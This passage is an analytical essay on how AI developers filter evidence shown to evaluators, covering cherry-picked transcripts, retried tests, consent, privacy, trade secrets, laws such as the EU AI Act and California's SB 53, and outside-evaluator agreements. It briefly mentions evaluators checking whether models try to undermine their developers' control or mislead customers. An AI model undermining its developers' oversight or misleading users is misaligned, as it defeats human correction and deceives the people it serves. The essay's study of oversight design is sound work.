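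Suppose a developer shows an approver ten transcripts of a model's work, none of which shows any misbehaviour. As before, 30 models in 100 are safe. A safe model never misbehaves, and an unsafe one misbehaves in one transcript in five. If the transcripts are a random sample, an unsafe model would produce ten clean ones only 11 per cent of the time, so the approver should think the model 80 per cent likely to be safe. If the developer picked ten clean transcripts from thousands, any model could have supplied them, and the probability should stay at 30 per cent. An approver who doesn't know the transcripts were picked will overestimate the probability by 50 percentage points.

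Knowing about the selection saves her from this error but doesn't give her the evidence a random sample would have. She could ask for a random sample and treat a refusal as a bad sign. Economists showed in the early 1980s that this can force disclosure, because every developer with good results will want to show them, so she can infer that those who refuse have worse ones.

Good excuses for silence weaken this pressure. Suppose that 80 models in 100 are safe, and that the developers of all 20 unsafe ones refuse to provide a sample. If nobody else refused, a refusal would prove that a model was unsafe. But if the developers of 48 safe models also refuse, to protect their users' privacy, a model whose developer refuses is still 71 per cent likely to be safe. An approver who requires a 50 per cent chance of safety will therefore approve all the models whose developers refuse, including the 20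 unsafe ones.

Some filters work just as well after disclosure, and some work only in secret.

| What the designer does | What happens once evaluators know |
|---|---|
| Hides which model wrote an answer | It still prevents bias, unless they can guess |
| Shows an assistant's quotations without its verdict | They still can't copy the verdict |
| Slants evidence to offset a known bias | They may correct for the slant, which undoes it |
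| Runs a test five times and reports only a pass | They discount the pass |
| Picks the most lenient test that will win approval | They still approve |

The information in the fourth row can change a decision. Suppose an unsafe model has a one-in-five chance of passing a test that safe models always pass. If 30 models in 100 are safe and each takes the test once, a model that passes is 68 per cent likely to be safe. If each model gets five independent attempts, two thirds of the unsafe models will pass at least once, and a model with at least one pass is only 39 per cent likely to be safe. An approver who knew about the retries would reject the model.

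If a filter would stop working once evaluators heard about it, it probably works by misleading them, and a developer should need a very strong reason to use it. The last row is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, because the approver in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example already knows everything about how the developer chose the test. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state what claim a test was designed for. This would help readers judge the test, but they would still lack the results of the stricter test that nobody ran.

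### Agreeing to a practice without the details

Some useful checks require a little secrecy. At many airports, software inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images of bags. Screeners know that this happens, but not when. Developers can likewise tell raters that some answers contain planted errors without saying which, and reveal the errors afterwards. The raters have agreed to the practice, and knowing the details in advance would defeat its purpose.

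How far such an agreement extends is less clear. Miller imagines a politician who asks an intern to collect only the arguments in favour of a bill. She will get a one-sided picture, but she asked for it, so the intern has no power over her. Suppose instead that the bill has several versions, and the intern secretly collects arguments only for the one he prefers, a slant she never asked for.

A rater who agrees to see an assistant's quotations without its verdict has consented to that omission, but not to the developer also removing quotations that embarrass the company. General consent is therefore enough only when the filtering rule leaves the developer little discretion. One could test this by giving an outsider the written rule and the same material, and seeing whether they would produce the same display.

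Raters should know what kinds of material the filtering rule removes and why, who wrote the rule, and what that person gains from the ratings. After submitting a rating, they should be able to ask for the removed material. Even so, a rater who needs the work may accept a rule she considers unfair, and she can't consent on behalf of the people who will use the system. Those people can object only if the developer publishes the rule.

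### Privacy, dangerous knowledge and trade secrets

Developers also withhold information for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. The case for withholding this material is that sharing it would do more harm than the loss of accuracy does. That case is weaker if a trusted evaluator can see the material without it being made public.

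Privacy is the reason for filtering that most clearly concerns other people's interests. When Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, access to its internal systems in October 2026, it withheld customer data. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness has not agreed to let an auditor read the conversation. But if a model misleads customers, the evidence is in those conversations. As a compromise, evaluators could write a search for suspicious exchanges, and the company could run it and report only the number of matches. Evaluators could check that the company ran the search properly by planting a few conversations of their own and seeing whether the count included them.

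In December 2011, an American advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave key methods out of two papers on how the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread between ferrets. The board had read the complete manuscripts. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, it recommended publication. The danger was a reason to limit what the public saw, but the board needed the full text to judge that danger. AI developers can make the same distinction. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs the company's approval to publish.

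Trade secrecy is easier to abuse than other reasons for withholding information from evaluators, because the company that benefits from secrecy also decides what counts as secret. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, Redwood Research had to guess how much training was involved when it estimated the damage from OpenAI's accidental grading of its models' reasoning.

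Companies have real secrets to protect, and according to Reuters, they worry that evaluators embedded in one laboratory could carry what they learn to a rival. One measure under discussion was to bar evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. Another was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, which could also discourage staff from speaking frankly to them.

### What the law requires

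Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to design them so that human overseers can understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

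Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require providers to show overseers everything. The provider of a hospital system could hide its confidence figures from doctors if they judged better without them and could still interpret and overrule its output. But the article applies to the use of finished systems, so it doesn't cover what raters see during training or what a developer shows an outside auditor.

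American states have concentrated on making developers publish information. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report how far they used outside evaluators, though it doesn't require them to hire any. Developers may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety. They must describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it, as far as those concerns allow, and they must keep the original for five years. This is a useful model for any filter, because readers learn that something is missing and an investigator can later recover it. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, takes effect in January 2027.

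The Decoder reports that Anthropic supported both of these measures and a similar bill in Illinois, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer thinks transparency is enough. He wants qualified third parties to test models for four kinds of risk, and a government agency to be able to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can with aircraft. Until a law requires such testing, outside evaluators' access depends mostly on what companies agree to.

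### What access outside evaluators have received

In September 2026, Amodei promised that outside evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

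Anthropic announced its terms a week later. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the company has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the highest tier, which adds employee-level access.

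OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can use some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs.

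| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access much like that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve it |
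| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work |

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This might well deter employees with safety concerns from making contact.

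OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and is glad the programme exists, but agrees that it doesn't provide the access Altman promised. METR's access to Anthropic comes much closer to that of an employee, though METR is the only evaluator to which Anthropic has given so much access.

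One important advantage of these arrangements over final-version testing is that the evaluators can describe their own filter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. METR did something similar when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. It listed the private evidence it had received (internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees) and tried to mark each conclusion that relied on it. Readers of such a review can at least tell which findings they have to take on trust.

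### Letting someone else choose

The obvious remedy for the developer's conflict of interest is to have someone else choose what evaluators see. In the approval example, suppose the approver uses her own test, which every safe model passes and four in five unsafe models fail. She approves 44 models in 100, of which 14 are unsafe, so 86 of her 100 decisions are correct. The developer can't win more approvals by adding a test, because the approver already approves every model that passes hers.

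However, a weak independent test could be worthless. If her test caught only two in five unsafe models, 72 models would pass, and only 42 per cent of those would be safe. She would need more evidence before approving any, and the developer could supply a second test just strict enough to persuade her. Sixty models would then pass both tests, half of them unsafe, and she would be right 70 times, the same as if she had no test of her own. In this example, her test helps only if it catches more than four in seven unsafe models. A developer could therefore welcome an independent auditor whose access was too limited to find much.

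Independent choosers also need to know what records exist, because an auditor can't request a log she has never heard of. Developers could provide an index of every kind of record they keep, as parties to a lawsuit often must, but they might leave something off it. Employees "help you find your blind spots," as Von Arx says, which is a strong argument for unsupervised conversations with them.

An auditor whom the developer selects and can replace is only partly independent, even if she is free to use her own methods. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers. But regulators have their own interests. The public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for a delay, so they may choose tests that reject many safe systems. Worsnip argues that readers of the news should consult several sources with different leanings instead of searching for an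 unbiased one, because outsiders can rarely tell what influenced a source. An overseer could likewise compare reports from three auditors, one chosen by the developer, one chosen by the regulator, and one nominated by a critic of the company.

### Who runs the full-information check

A full-information check can reveal a bad filter even if the developer designed the filter. But a developer who also controls the check can spoil it, as with any other test, by picking easy cases or by running it several times and publishing the best result. Someone else should therefore draw the sample at random after the first verdicts, and the developer should commit beforehand to publishing the result. The developer also has to keep the material it withheld, as California requires for redactions.

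Redactions need a similar check. METR can publicly question a redaction that Anthropic requires, but readers can't tell who is right without seeing the missing text. American judges read disputed documents in private before deciding whether a party may withhold them. A referee trusted by both sides could do the same for safety reports. If one redaction in ten hid an important finding, a referee who read 20 redactions chosen at random would have an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one that did.

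Even a well-run check covers only what evaluators are allowed to see. As long as no outsider may see customer conversations, a check that evaluators call complete will miss any fault that appears only there, and training could make such a fault more common without changing the result. Evaluators can partly close this gap by sending the company searches to run, as described above. They should list in their report any material these searches don't cover, and avoid drawing conclusions about it.
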